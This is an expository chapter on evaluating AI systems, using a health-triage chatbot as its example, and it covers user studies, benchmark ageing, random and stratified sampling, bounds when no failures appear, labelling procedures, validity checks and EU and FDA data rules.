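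Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, and for each one they chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

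Three groups could consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o for one group, Llama 3 for another and Command R+ for the third. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
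| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The scenarios and the answer key were the same in both rows of the table, so wrong labels can hardly explain the 60-point drop. Bean and colleagues looked at the conversations to find the cause.

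Participants did not always give the models all the information in the scenario. Given the full scenario, each model named a relevant condition at least 90% of the time, but in conversations with participants this fell to between 66% and 73%. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

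Participants also often missed good advice from the models. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants picked out the correct ones only slightly better than chance, with 38.7% of their final answers correct. The models were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

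Unlike in an ordinary benchmark, the model in this study received a layperson's partial description instead of a doctor's complete one, and the researchers scored the person's decision instead of the model's answer. A company whose chatbot helps patients decide what to do needs to know how good those decisions are.

Real participants are expensive, so Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 exam questions about the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

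Language models playing patients didn't predict the results well either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the human participants did. These scores also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard.

The participants read about an illness they didn't have, and fear or pain might change how people describe their symptoms. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the 34.5% isn't a good estimate for current chatbots. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. To find out, a company would have to test its own chatbot with people.

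Unrealistic conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their test required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested the effect of those rules on five other models. They gave each model an asthma emergency 25 times where it had to answer with one of the four letters, and 25 times where it could answer in its own words. With the letters, GPT-5.2 was right 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time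 in both formats.

The overall effect was smaller. Across 17 scenarios, replacing the exam format with the kind of message a patient might write raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the exam rules from some of the original study's prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available where they worked. Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the free-text answers. The two grading models agreed closely (kappa = 0.921), but they could have made the same mistakes. The experiment shows that a test's format can produce failures, but it doesn't show that the chatbots are safe for real patients, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

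### Google's eye-screening tool in Thai clinics

Lighting, equipment and internet connections can matter as much as the users. Google found this when it tested a tool that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but it had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer could take ten weeks.

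According to *MIT Technology Review*'s article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google's software could detect diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined how the software would work in practice. Over eight months, the researchers visited 11 clinics, where they observed and interviewed nurses.

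Google's developers had trained the software on high-quality images and designed it to reject any that weren't clear enough. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also needed to upload each image over a slow internet connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

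Software can reasonably reject a photo that is too dark, but an accuracy score that covers only the accepted images doesn't count the rejections. If the software rejects a fifth of the images and is right about 90% of the rest, it gives a correct result for only 72% of all the images. Leaving unclear photos out of a test hides the rejections, just as deleting disputed messages hides the chatbot's errors on them.

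During the study, the team changed its procedure to have eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patients' records, so that only people who needed an appointment had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The tool did better in a later study at nine primary care sites in Thailand, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, where it performed about as well as retina specialists. Its precision was 79.2%, compared with 75.6% for the specialists. The specialists' specificity was 95.5%, about the same as the chatbot program's in the example above, but roughly a quarter of their positive results were wrong because most people screened didn't have the disease.

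Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings with the model and licensed it to partners in India and Thailand. The number of screenings shows that clinics can use the model at scale, but not how accurate it is at each clinic.

### How a fixed dataset goes out of date

A test set that matches real use when a team builds it will match less well over time. New users can change the inputs. If a university signs up for the health chatbot, for example, more of the messages will be about anxiety and contraception and fewer about heart disease. New features also change the inputs. Once patients can upload photos, some will write only "should I worry about this?" under a picture, and a test set of text messages won't include anything like that.

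Events can change the right answer to the same message. If a manufacturer discovers that a batch of inhalers is faulty, "my new inhaler doesn't seem to do much" may go from routine to urgent. The chatbot can have a similar effect. When patients learn that mentioning chest pain gets a faster reply, some will mention it for minor problems, which makes the words weaker evidence of an emergency.

Factual benchmarks have this problem whenever the facts change. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examines several that researchers still use widely but nobody has systematically updated. Citations of two of them, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, passed 1,000 in 2024 alone. If the stored answer is out of date, a model that gives the current answer loses a point. Some tests also supply a passage for the model to read, and an outdated passage can lead it to an outdated answer.

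Thomas and colleagues measured how quickly test scores lose their value. They used 12 datasets in which every item has a date, including patents, court cases and medical papers. They tested 13 open models, six of them in two modes, for a total of 19 versions. The models stayed the same, so any change in a model's score came from differences between older and newer items.

They then used each model's score on items from one period to predict its score on items from a later period. The predictions got steadily worse as the gap between the periods grew, and scores did not suddenly become useless at any particular age. Very large errors increased the most. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of dated programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the prediction used a 12-month-old score instead of a one-month-old score.

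A model's scores don't always fall on newer items. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both did worse on more recent scientific papers when identifying which study a passage cited, but better on more recent news when answering questions about it. A team therefore can't correct an old score by subtracting a few points for each year.

A benchmark can give more weight to recent items. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average over all earlier years, reduced the average prediction error by about a third. On LiveCodeBench, using only the latest month's score reduced the error by 45.1%. That benefit remained after Thomas and colleagues accounted for the models' training cutoff dates, so it doesn't just reflect models having seen the older problems before.

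Old items can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. Thomas and colleagues measured how often each method picked a model at least two percentage points less accurate than the best one available. Methods that took the yearly dates into account roughly halved how often this happened. With monthly data, using only the latest score made the predictions more accurate but didn't lead to better choices, because much of the prediction error had affected all the models alike and removing it didn't change their ranking.

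*Still Fresh?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that search through documents. Most scored lower on a 2025 snapshot of the documents than on a 2024 one. Their ranking barely changed on one measure, with a correlation of 0.978 (1 means an identical order), but on another the correlation was only 0.692, so some models changed places. The chatbot company might still be able to use its ageing set of 400 messages to choose between two products, even after the set no longer reliably shows how often either one is wrong.

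## Drawing the cases from real use

To find out how often its software is wrong, the chatbot company needs messages like the ones patients send. The most reliable way to get them is to define which messages count, then sample from those at random.

### From the decision to the draw

The company should start with the decision that the score will inform, because "How good is the software?" is too vague to determine which messages to collect. One such decision is whether nurses should first read the messages that the software marks urgent. Deciding whether the software can answer patients at night, when no nurse is on duty, needs a different sample, because people who write at 3 a.m. probably have different problems from people who write at noon.

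Next, the company defines the deployment population in enough detail that two people would agree on whether a given message belongs to it. If the decision is about the order in which nurses read messages, the definition might look like this:

| | Deployment population |
|---|---|
| Users | Patients of ten clinics, and relatives who write for them |
| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Channels | Website form and phone app, including dictated messages |
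| Period | The next 12 months, including the winter flu season |
| Tools | Photo uploads allowed; the software can't open medical records |

The company then needs a sampling frame, which is the list or log it will draw from. The obvious choice is the server's log of the past 12 months. No log matches the population exactly, so the company should list whom the log omits. The server's log might leave out people who gave up when the page failed to load, Spanish speakers whose messages go to a separate inbox, and patients of a clinic that joined last week. It may also contain items that don't belong, such as test messages from staff.

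Even a rough estimate of how much is missing helps. Suppose the log omits 10% of the population and the software is wrong on 6% of the rest. Its overall error rate could be anywhere from 5.4%, if it gets every omitted message right, to 15.4%, if it gets every one wrong. If the log omits only 1%, the range is 5.9% to 6.9%, and finding the missing messages may not be worthwhile.

A computer should then pick the messages at random, because someone who scrolls through the log looking for typical messages will tend to skip the confusing ones.

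The company should also store each message's probability of selection. Suppose it draws 100 messages from each clinic. A message from a clinic that received 500 has a 20% chance of selection, while one from a clinic that received 50,000 has a 0.2% chance. Each selected message stands for 5 messages at the small clinic and 500 at the large one. Without the recorded probabilities, nobody will be able to weight the messages correctly later, and the small clinic will count far too much in the average.

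### Sampling more of the rare messages

If 1% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten urgent ones. Stratified sampling can provide more. The team divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each, taking a larger share of the groups that matter most. It then weights the results to correct for the imbalance.

Suppose the log holds 100,000 messages, and a keyword filter marks 2% as high risk because they contain words such as "bleeding". The company draws 500 marked and 500 unmarked messages and finds out which senders needed care that day.

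| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the log | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Messages labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Probability of selection | 25% | 0.51% |
| Weight (1 / probability) | 4 | 196 |
| Urgent messages found | 200 | 1 |
| Estimated urgent messages in the log | 800 | 196 |

The weighted estimate is 996 urgent messages out of 100,000, or about 1.0%. Without weights, the company would estimate 20.1%, from 201 urgent messages out of 1,000. The filter misses an estimated 196 of the 996 urgent messages, or about 20%.

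Every score from this sample, including the precision of the software's alerts, needs the same weights. Suppose the software finds 190 of the 200 urgent messages in the high-risk group and misses the one in the low-risk group. Its unweighted sensitivity is 190/201, or 95%, but its weighted sensitivity is (190 × 4) / 996, or 76%.

The estimate that the filter misses 20% of urgent messages is very uncertain because it depends on a single message. If the staff had found no urgent messages in the low-risk group, the estimate would have been zero. Two would have made it 33%, and three 42%. One urgent message in 500 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.005% to 1.1% for the true rate in that group. The filter could therefore miss anywhere from less than 1% to 58% of urgent messages, even if the 40% rate in the high-risk group is exactly right. The prevalence estimate is less uncertain, with a range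 of about 0.8% to 1.9%.

An ordinary random sample of 1,000 would have given an estimate about as imprecise. If it had contained ten urgent messages and the filter had missed two, the range for the miss rate would have been 3% to 56%. Stratifying gave the company 200 urgent messages to study, but it hardly improved the estimate of how many urgent messages the filter misses.

The company could narrow that range by labeling many more low-risk messages. With 10,000 it might find 20 urgent ones, and the range would shrink to between 13% and 27%. It would be cheaper to have a model rank the low-risk messages by how worrying they seem, then sample more heavily from the top. The company would still have to label some messages from the bottom, because the model may miss the same emergencies as the filter.

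### When a sample contains no failures

If the staff had found no urgent messages among the 500 low-risk ones, the company might have concluded that the filter misses nothing. But a sample can easily contain no examples of something rare. If an event happens in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

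(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur traces the formula to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts without a harmful answer, it gives Kaur's limit of 0.57%. For 500 messages with none urgent, it gives 0.6%, so the filter could still be missing 42% of all urgent messages.

Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 cases without a failure. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

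Kaur also works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no harm, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. A clean result on the same benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence about rare harms than about common ones.

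For rare harms, Kaur recommends finding better ways to provoke a failure rather than adding more prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt is then as informative as a clean run of about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 0.1% example. A team can't learn which kind of model it has from an attack that works equally well on both. These numbers are illustrative, and for a real attack a team would have to estimate both success rates, which is hard without models it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

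All these limits assume that the cases are roughly independent. Ten messages from one patient about the same rash, or ten rewordings of one prompt, aren't independent, because if the software handles one well, it will probably handle the others well too. Kohli's formula for the effective number of votes from a panel of judges also works here, with messages in place of judges. Suppose the 520 cases are ten messages from each of 52 patients, and the correlation between outcomes for the same patient is 0.5. Each patient's ten messages then count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent cases. The effective sample is about 95, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 3.2%.

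A team that has seen no failures can't estimate this correlation, because all its outcomes are the same. It can be cautious and count patients instead of messages, which gives a limit of just under 6%. It can also avoid most of the problem by drawing one message from each of 520 patients. It would then need to weight the results, since each message from a patient who sent 40 is less likely to be chosen than the only message from someone else.

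### Separate sets for random and hard cases

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures, so teams also search for them. *AI Evals*, a guide based on questions from a course taken by engineers and product managers, describes several methods: grouping similar conversations and sampling from each group, looking at extremes such as very long conversations, having a model flag likely failures, and reading the conversations that users complained about.

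Each method misses some failures. According to the guide, a model trained to flag failures is more likely to flag the kinds it was trained on, and complaints miss the problems that users don't report. A patient whom the chatbot wrongly reassures may be satisfied with the answer and not complain. The guide therefore advises keeping some randomly chosen conversations in every batch.

Hard cases are valuable, but a team should store and score them separately. Suppose the company's software gets 6% of 1,000 random messages wrong, and 40% of another 200 that staff chose because they were difficult. The combined error rate is (60 + 80) / 1,200, or 11.7%, which describes neither set. Weighting can't fix this, because nobody knows the probability that a staff member would notice a given message and add it.

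The combined score is also a misleading measure of progress. If engineers work on the 200 hard messages until the software gets only 10% of them wrong, the combined error rate falls from 11.7% to 6.7%. Patients may see no change, since the error rate on random messages could still be 6%.

Hard cases can also make comparisons between products unfair. If staff collect messages because the current software got them wrong, that software scores zero on them by definition. A rival that gets half of them right looks much better, even if it fails on many other messages that the current software handles well. To compare the two fairly, the company can use the random set, or collect hard cases without looking at how either product answered.

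The two sets can also differ in size. *AI Evals* suggests starting with about 100 varied conversations to learn how a product fails, and continuing until more conversations show no new failures. That is sensible for finding common problems, but even if the 100 were a random sample, a failure that appeared in none of them could still affect up to 3% of conversations.

The hard set works well as a list of requirements. If the chatbot once told someone with a suspected stroke to rest, the company should test that case before every release, even if such cases are rare.

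### Teams without real traffic

A company that hasn't launched its product has no log to sample from. It can choose among several substitutes:

| Source | Advantage | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a few real users | Shows how people use the product | Volunteers may be healthier or better with technology than other patients |
| Shadow run, where the software processes real messages but nobody acts on its answers | Supplies real messages without exposing patients to the software's mistakes | People may write differently to a chatbot, and can't react to answers they never see |
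| Public chat logs | Cheap, with real wording | Different users, tasks and tools |
| Synthetic items, which people or models invent | Can cover rare situations on purpose | How often each situation occurs |

For the health chatbot, a shadow run is probably the best start. Patients already send messages to the clinics' nurses, so the company could run its software on a random sample of these and compare the results with what the patients turned out to need. It could then pilot the chatbot with a nurse checking every answer before the patient sees it. A company that has an older chatbot can also replay past conversations with the new version, as OpenAI does.

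Public logs are a weaker substitute. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Kaur used for comparison, mostly contains ordinary chats, so it would be of little use for learning how worried patients describe symptoms to their own clinic. A team could search it for health questions but would also have to consider which ones the search missed.

Synthetic items are more useful when a team plans the variety in advance. *AI Evals* recommends listing the ways requests differ, combining these into short descriptions, and then having a model write a message from each. For the chatbot, one combination might be "chest pain, daughter writing for her father, dictated in Spanish". Asking a model for 100 test messages without a plan tends to produce generic, repetitive ones.

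The guide also warns that synthetic data can't show how common a failure is in real use. If half of the invented messages mention chest pain, that only reflects how the set was planned. The guide lists medicine, little-used languages and underrepresented groups among the areas where invented examples are least reliable. A health chatbot could involve all of these, so the company should replace its synthetic items with real messages as soon as it can.

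### Bias from consent and privacy filters

A company with plenty of traffic may not be allowed to read all of it. If it uses only messages from patients who consent, its sample will differ from the population whenever consent is related to what people write about. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are urgent, and senders consent to the use of 40% of the urgent messages and 70% of the others. The company can use 400 urgent messages and 69,300 others, so urgent messages make up 0.57% of its sample instead of 1%.

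Weighting can correct some of this. If older patients agree less often, the company can give more weight to the older patients who do agree. But weighting by age doesn't help if patients with embarrassing or frightening symptoms refuse more often than others of the same age.

Privacy filters cause a similar problem. A filter that deletes every message containing a name will remove many messages from parents and carers, who often name the person they're worried about. One that blanks out numbers would turn "she took 30 tablets" into a message that nobody can label. *AI Evals* advises checking that edits to a conversation preserve the behaviour the team wants to evaluate. It also says people need to check the output of redaction tools, which can miss sensitive details.

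Where developers can't see the messages, the guide suggests working with experts who can. A nurse with the right to read patients' messages could label a small random sample of those the filter removed, and tell the company only how many were urgent and how many the software got wrong. The company would then have an estimate for the messages it can't see. It should also record how many messages each filter removes by language, clinic and channel, which doesn't require anyone to read them.

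### GitHub's secret scanner

GitHub, the code-hosting service, scans customers' code for passwords, keys and other credentials left there by mistake. Some harmless strings look like credentials and cause false alarms. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how the company tested a language model meant to remove these false alarms.

GitHub began with the decision it had to make, which was whether the model could reduce false alarms while still alerting programmers to enough real credentials to be safe. Hiding a real credential can do more harm than showing a programmer one extra alert, so GitHub set a limit in advance on how much recall (also called sensitivity, here the share of real credentials that still produce an alert) could fall. It would reject a version that broke this limit, even if that version removed many more false alarms than one that stayed within it.

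The test items kept the surrounding code, including parts that might distract the model. In a simplified example, the model has to judge a string stored under the generic name "candidate_value", but a nearby line contains "example_token". The model may write a plausible explanation about the wrong string. A test set of isolated strings would never reveal this mistake.

GitHub also had records of what programmers did with earlier alerts, but didn't treat them as ground truth. A programmer might close an alert because it was false, because they had already replaced the credential, because they accepted the risk, or because the alert was blocking their work. Counting every closed alert as a false alarm would have rewarded the model for hiding real credentials. GitHub recommends reviewing important or ambiguous groups by hand.

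GitHub used public datasets and synthetic examples only to fill gaps. It rewrote outside examples to fit its task and created others from realistic failures, such as placeholders and test code that resemble real credentials.

On the final test set, the system removed 95% of false alarms and kept recall within the limit. GitHub says this was reason enough to start a controlled online experiment, but didn't prove how the system would behave in every situation. That caution seems right. GitHub's account doesn't give the size of the test set, the recall limit or the way the items were drawn, so outsiders can't tell how closely the 95% should match what programmers see. For example, the figure would be too high if GitHub added many synthetic false alarms of a kind the model handles well.

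Alerts are the right sampling frame for this decision because the model only classifies strings that the scanner has already flagged. To estimate how many credentials it misses altogether, GitHub would also need a sample of code that produced no alert, just as the chatbot company had to label messages that its keyword filter had rated low risk.

### What the law asks for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also take into account the place, context and behaviour particular to the setting where people will use the system. If developers build a system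 without training a model, these rules apply only to the test data.

Developers must also state what they assume the data measure and represent, and identify any gaps in the data that would prevent them from complying with the Act. The list of people missing from a sampling frame would belong in that record. Recital 67, one of the Act's explanatory passages, applies the same standard to labels as to the rest of the data.

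Article 10 gives no sample size and doesn't require random sampling, so much depends on how regulators and standards bodies interpret "sufficiently". The Commission's summary of the article, which isn't legally binding, is stricter than the law because it says that datasets must be free of errors and omits "to the best extent possible".

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Software that decides which patients need care soonest might belong to either group. A company that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally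 keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

The same regulation lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work for this purpose, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

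The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its most detailed advice on test data is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding draft from January 2025. The final version was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, and the document was still a draft in July 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, but that paper isn't guidance.

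In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their data represent the people who will use the device or be assessed by it. Manufacturers should describe the mix of ages, sexes, ethnic groups and disease severity, along with the equipment and places involved, and report results for subgroups. They should also explain how any synthetic data were made and why those data suit the purpose.

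One recommendation is that manufacturers should process test data only in ways that match real use, and justify excluding any data by showing that the finished device would exclude it too. This would have exposed the problem in the Thai eye clinics. A company could still leave blurry photos out of its accuracy score if its device rejects them, but it would have to say so, and a reviewer could ask how many patients would go without a result.

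The draft says that data from one site are generally not enough to judge whether a sample is representative, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Three is a small number if clinics differ a lot. Ten thousand patients from three clinics can give a precise error rate for those clinics, but only three observations of how the rate varies between clinics.

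## Labelling with evidence from outside the team

Once the chatbot company has drawn a random sample of real messages, annotators have to decide which senders needed care that day. A careful labelling procedure prevents many mistakes, but it can't reveal the ones the whole team shares. To find those, the company needs an outside criterion, which is evidence of the sender's true condition that doesn't come from the annotators' judgement, such as a blood test or a later diagnosis.

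### From a definition to a final label

Harvey and colleagues borrow a sequence of steps from the social sciences: define the concept, turn it into a procedure, apply the procedure, then test the results. Teams often skip the definition and begin with a rule such as "mark chest pain urgent". The company should first define "urgent", perhaps as "waiting until tomorrow would put this person at serious risk". Staff can then see that a rule is wrong when it conflicts with the definition, as this one does by leaving out someone who has run out of insulin.

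Annotators should know the subject or have a stake in the answer. Nurses who assign appointments can judge urgency, but patients can better judge whether a reply was easy to understand. For messages in Spanish, *AI Evals* recommends a reviewer who knows both the language and the users' culture, because a translation can lose the tone. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people, all of whom had struggled to choose between experts, crowd workers and AI. Two of them said AI made fewer errors than people, but its errors were harder to explain.

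Annotators should see at least what the real decision-maker would see, which for the chatbot includes the sender's medical record and earlier messages. Tidying the data can remove important clues. One interviewee was preparing websites' terms of service for crowd workers to rate for clarity. Stripping out the page code would make the text easier to read, but could also remove the bold type, font sizes and colours that affect how clear the terms are to a visitor.

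Each nurse then labels the messages alone, choosing "urgent", "not urgent" or "unsure" and giving a short reason. Anyone who chooses "unsure" should also note what would settle the question. This shows whether the guidelines need a clearer rule or the nurse needs another fact about the patient, which rewriting the guidelines can't provide.

When nurses disagree, *AI Evals* suggests asking which part of the guidelines caused the disagreement and what rule would settle the next case like it. The team adds that rule and relabels the messages it affects. If the nurses still disagree, an expert decides and records why. The company might store something like this:

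| | |
|---|---|
| Message | "Out of my tablets since Friday, bit shaky" |
| First labels | Nurse A: not urgent (prescription request). Nurse B: urgent (shaky). Nurse C: unsure (which tablets?) |
| Evidence | The pharmacy confirms that the tablets are steroids, which can be dangerous to stop suddenly |
| Final label | Urgent |
| New rule | Find out which medicine has run out before marking a prescription request "not urgent" |
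| Messages to relabel | 31 earlier prescription requests |

A majority vote could not have decided this case because each option had one vote. The recorded reasons also let someone outside the team check the decision a year later.

Finally, the company should include some old messages in later batches without telling the nurses which ones. This test-retest check can reveal both careless mistakes and changes in a nurse's standards.

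### Why criteria change while people label

People often don't know exactly what they want until they read some examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine experienced developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. In the standard task, the model listed well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. The developers graded some of its answers with a thumbs up or down, and a tool called EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades.

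The developers needed criteria to grade answers, but could work out those criteria only by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad answer they hadn't expected, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two developers at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call these changes "criteria drift".

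A wish for reliability can make labels less valid. For example, one developer twice gave an answer a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

Adding a criterion improves the labels when an example reveals a real need, but relaxing one because the model rarely meets it is more dangerous, since the standard then depends on the system it is supposed to test. Nurses who read 200 curt replies from the chatbot may start to call a merely adequate reply "kind". A written definition of "kind" helps them check whether patients' needs have changed or only the nurses' own expectations.

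The study was small, and each developer had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers were adapting them to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on the idea of finding criteria in examples, but argues that this isn't enough for scoring, because the criteria must also combine into rules that cover every input.

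*AI Evals* advises teams to read some examples before writing detailed criteria, since reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. The company could start with 100 practice messages, revise the guidelines until they stop changing much, and only then label the test set. If the criteria change again halfway through, the nurses need to recheck the messages they have already labelled so that the first 200 labels and the last 200 follow the same criteria.

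Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how much experts' ratings vary over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but each researcher also rated one human-written idea in both rounds, without being told they would see it again. The correlation between the two ratings of that idea was only 0.59. For any one researcher, a change of less than about 4.4 points on the 10-point scale could have been noise.

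The researchers' criteria may not have changed. Their average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, and they gave about the same weight to qualities such as originality. But the variation affected the evaluation of the AI system. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the system to choose ideas that matched the researchers' ratings. Its apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. The chatbot company can use hidden repeats in the same way, to tell whether its replies have improved or its nurses have become more generous.

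### One expert or a panel

*AI Evals* advises most small and medium-sized companies to put a single expert, whom it calls a "benevolent dictator", in charge of the standard. One nurse, for example, can apply a new criterion to 400 messages without calling a meeting. The guide also warns that if a company seems to need five experts to judge one conversation, its product's scope may be too broad.

Having one person decide the label works best when the label is a choice the company is entitled to make, such as how much detail a reply should include. If three people disagree, a majority vote can produce a mixture of standards that nobody would have chosen. Having one person decide also makes sense when only that person has the relevant knowledge.

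A panel is better when patients from different backgrounds would reasonably judge a reply differently, or when the label is a matter of fact and the members are likely to make different mistakes. Three nurses from one clinic may all miss a danger that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor might notice. Panels of models have this problem too. Kohli found that nine LLM judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

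When only one expert labels the messages, mistakes are harder to notice because there are no colleagues' labels to compare. The company could ask a nurse from another clinic to label 50 randomly chosen messages without seeing the expert's answers. It should also compare some of the expert's labels with what happened to the patients.

### Five checks on validity

Researchers who study measurement distinguish several kinds of validity, and each one suggests a test that the company can run.

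| Kind | What it means | Test for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The labels cover the whole concept | Ask outside clinicians to list reasons for needing care that day, and look for any that the guidelines omit |
| Convergent | The labels match other good measures of the same thing | Compare them with the urgency ratings of nurses who phoned the same senders |
| Discriminant | The labels don't depend on things that shouldn't matter | Change a message's spelling or politeness but not its symptoms, and see whether the label changes |
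| Predictive | The labels predict later events that they should predict | Compare how many "urgent" and "not urgent" senders had emergency treatment within a week |
| Consequential | Acting on the labels has acceptable effects | Check whether any group of patients waits longer once nurses follow the software's order |

A content check can begin before labelling starts. One of the managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed asked people who knew the underlying theory to rate each label definition for clarity, brevity, practicality and fit with the theory.

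Thomas and colleagues give an example close to a convergent check in *Beyond Agreement*. People training as tutors wrote what they would say to a student who had made a mistake, and also answered multiple-choice questions on the same skill. Human grades for the written answers correlated with the multiple-choice scores at 0.42, and grades from two language models correlated at 0.41 and 0.48. The multiple-choice questions had fixed answers, so this comparison didn't depend on treating the human grades as the truth. But with only 88 people, the differences between these correlations are too small to show which grader was best.

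A convergent check is weak if both measures could share a mistake. Two nurses who followed the faulty prescription rule would confirm each other's ratings, even if one of them had phoned the patient.

Discriminant checks can reveal that labels carry information they shouldn't. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2019 study of widely used language benchmarks in which a model could often identify the annotator who wrote an example. Models trained on such data may learn the annotators' habits instead of the task.

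LLM judges need a discriminant check as well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for each of 1,000 health conversations and left the conversations unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time. It reversed in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, so the verdicts seem to have depended largely on something other than the criterion. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand. Still, a company can easily run the same test on its own judge with criteria reversed by a person.

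For a predictive check, the team should decide in advance what the labels ought to predict. Harvey and colleagues describe a project in which annotators labelled people's emotions at particular moments in a video, but the project team judged the labels by whether software trained on them could predict if someone was "generally sad". Accurate predictions of general sadness wouldn't show that the labels for particular moments were right.

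*Beyond Agreement* also describes Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant that suggests teaching strategies to tutors. Tutors with the assistant used more of the strategies experts consider good, and their students learned more, especially those with lower-rated tutors. This supports the experts' idea of good teaching. But the study didn't test whether students learned more when their tutors used a particular strategy more often, so it is weaker evidence about whether each label was right.

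Exact labels can still harm patients when people act on them, as the health-cost figures harmed Black patients. Harvey and colleagues also warn that labels can make value judgements look like objective facts. A nurse who sees "not urgent" on a screen may not know that the label reflects someone's decision about how much risk is acceptable.

### Later outcomes and laboratory tests

A predictive check compares groups of patients, but the company can also use later evidence to label each message. A doctor could read the sender's record from the following week and decide whether waiting a day would have put the sender at serious risk. This still takes judgement, but the doctor has test results and a diagnosis that the original annotators didn't have. The doctor shouldn't see the software's answer or the staff's labels.

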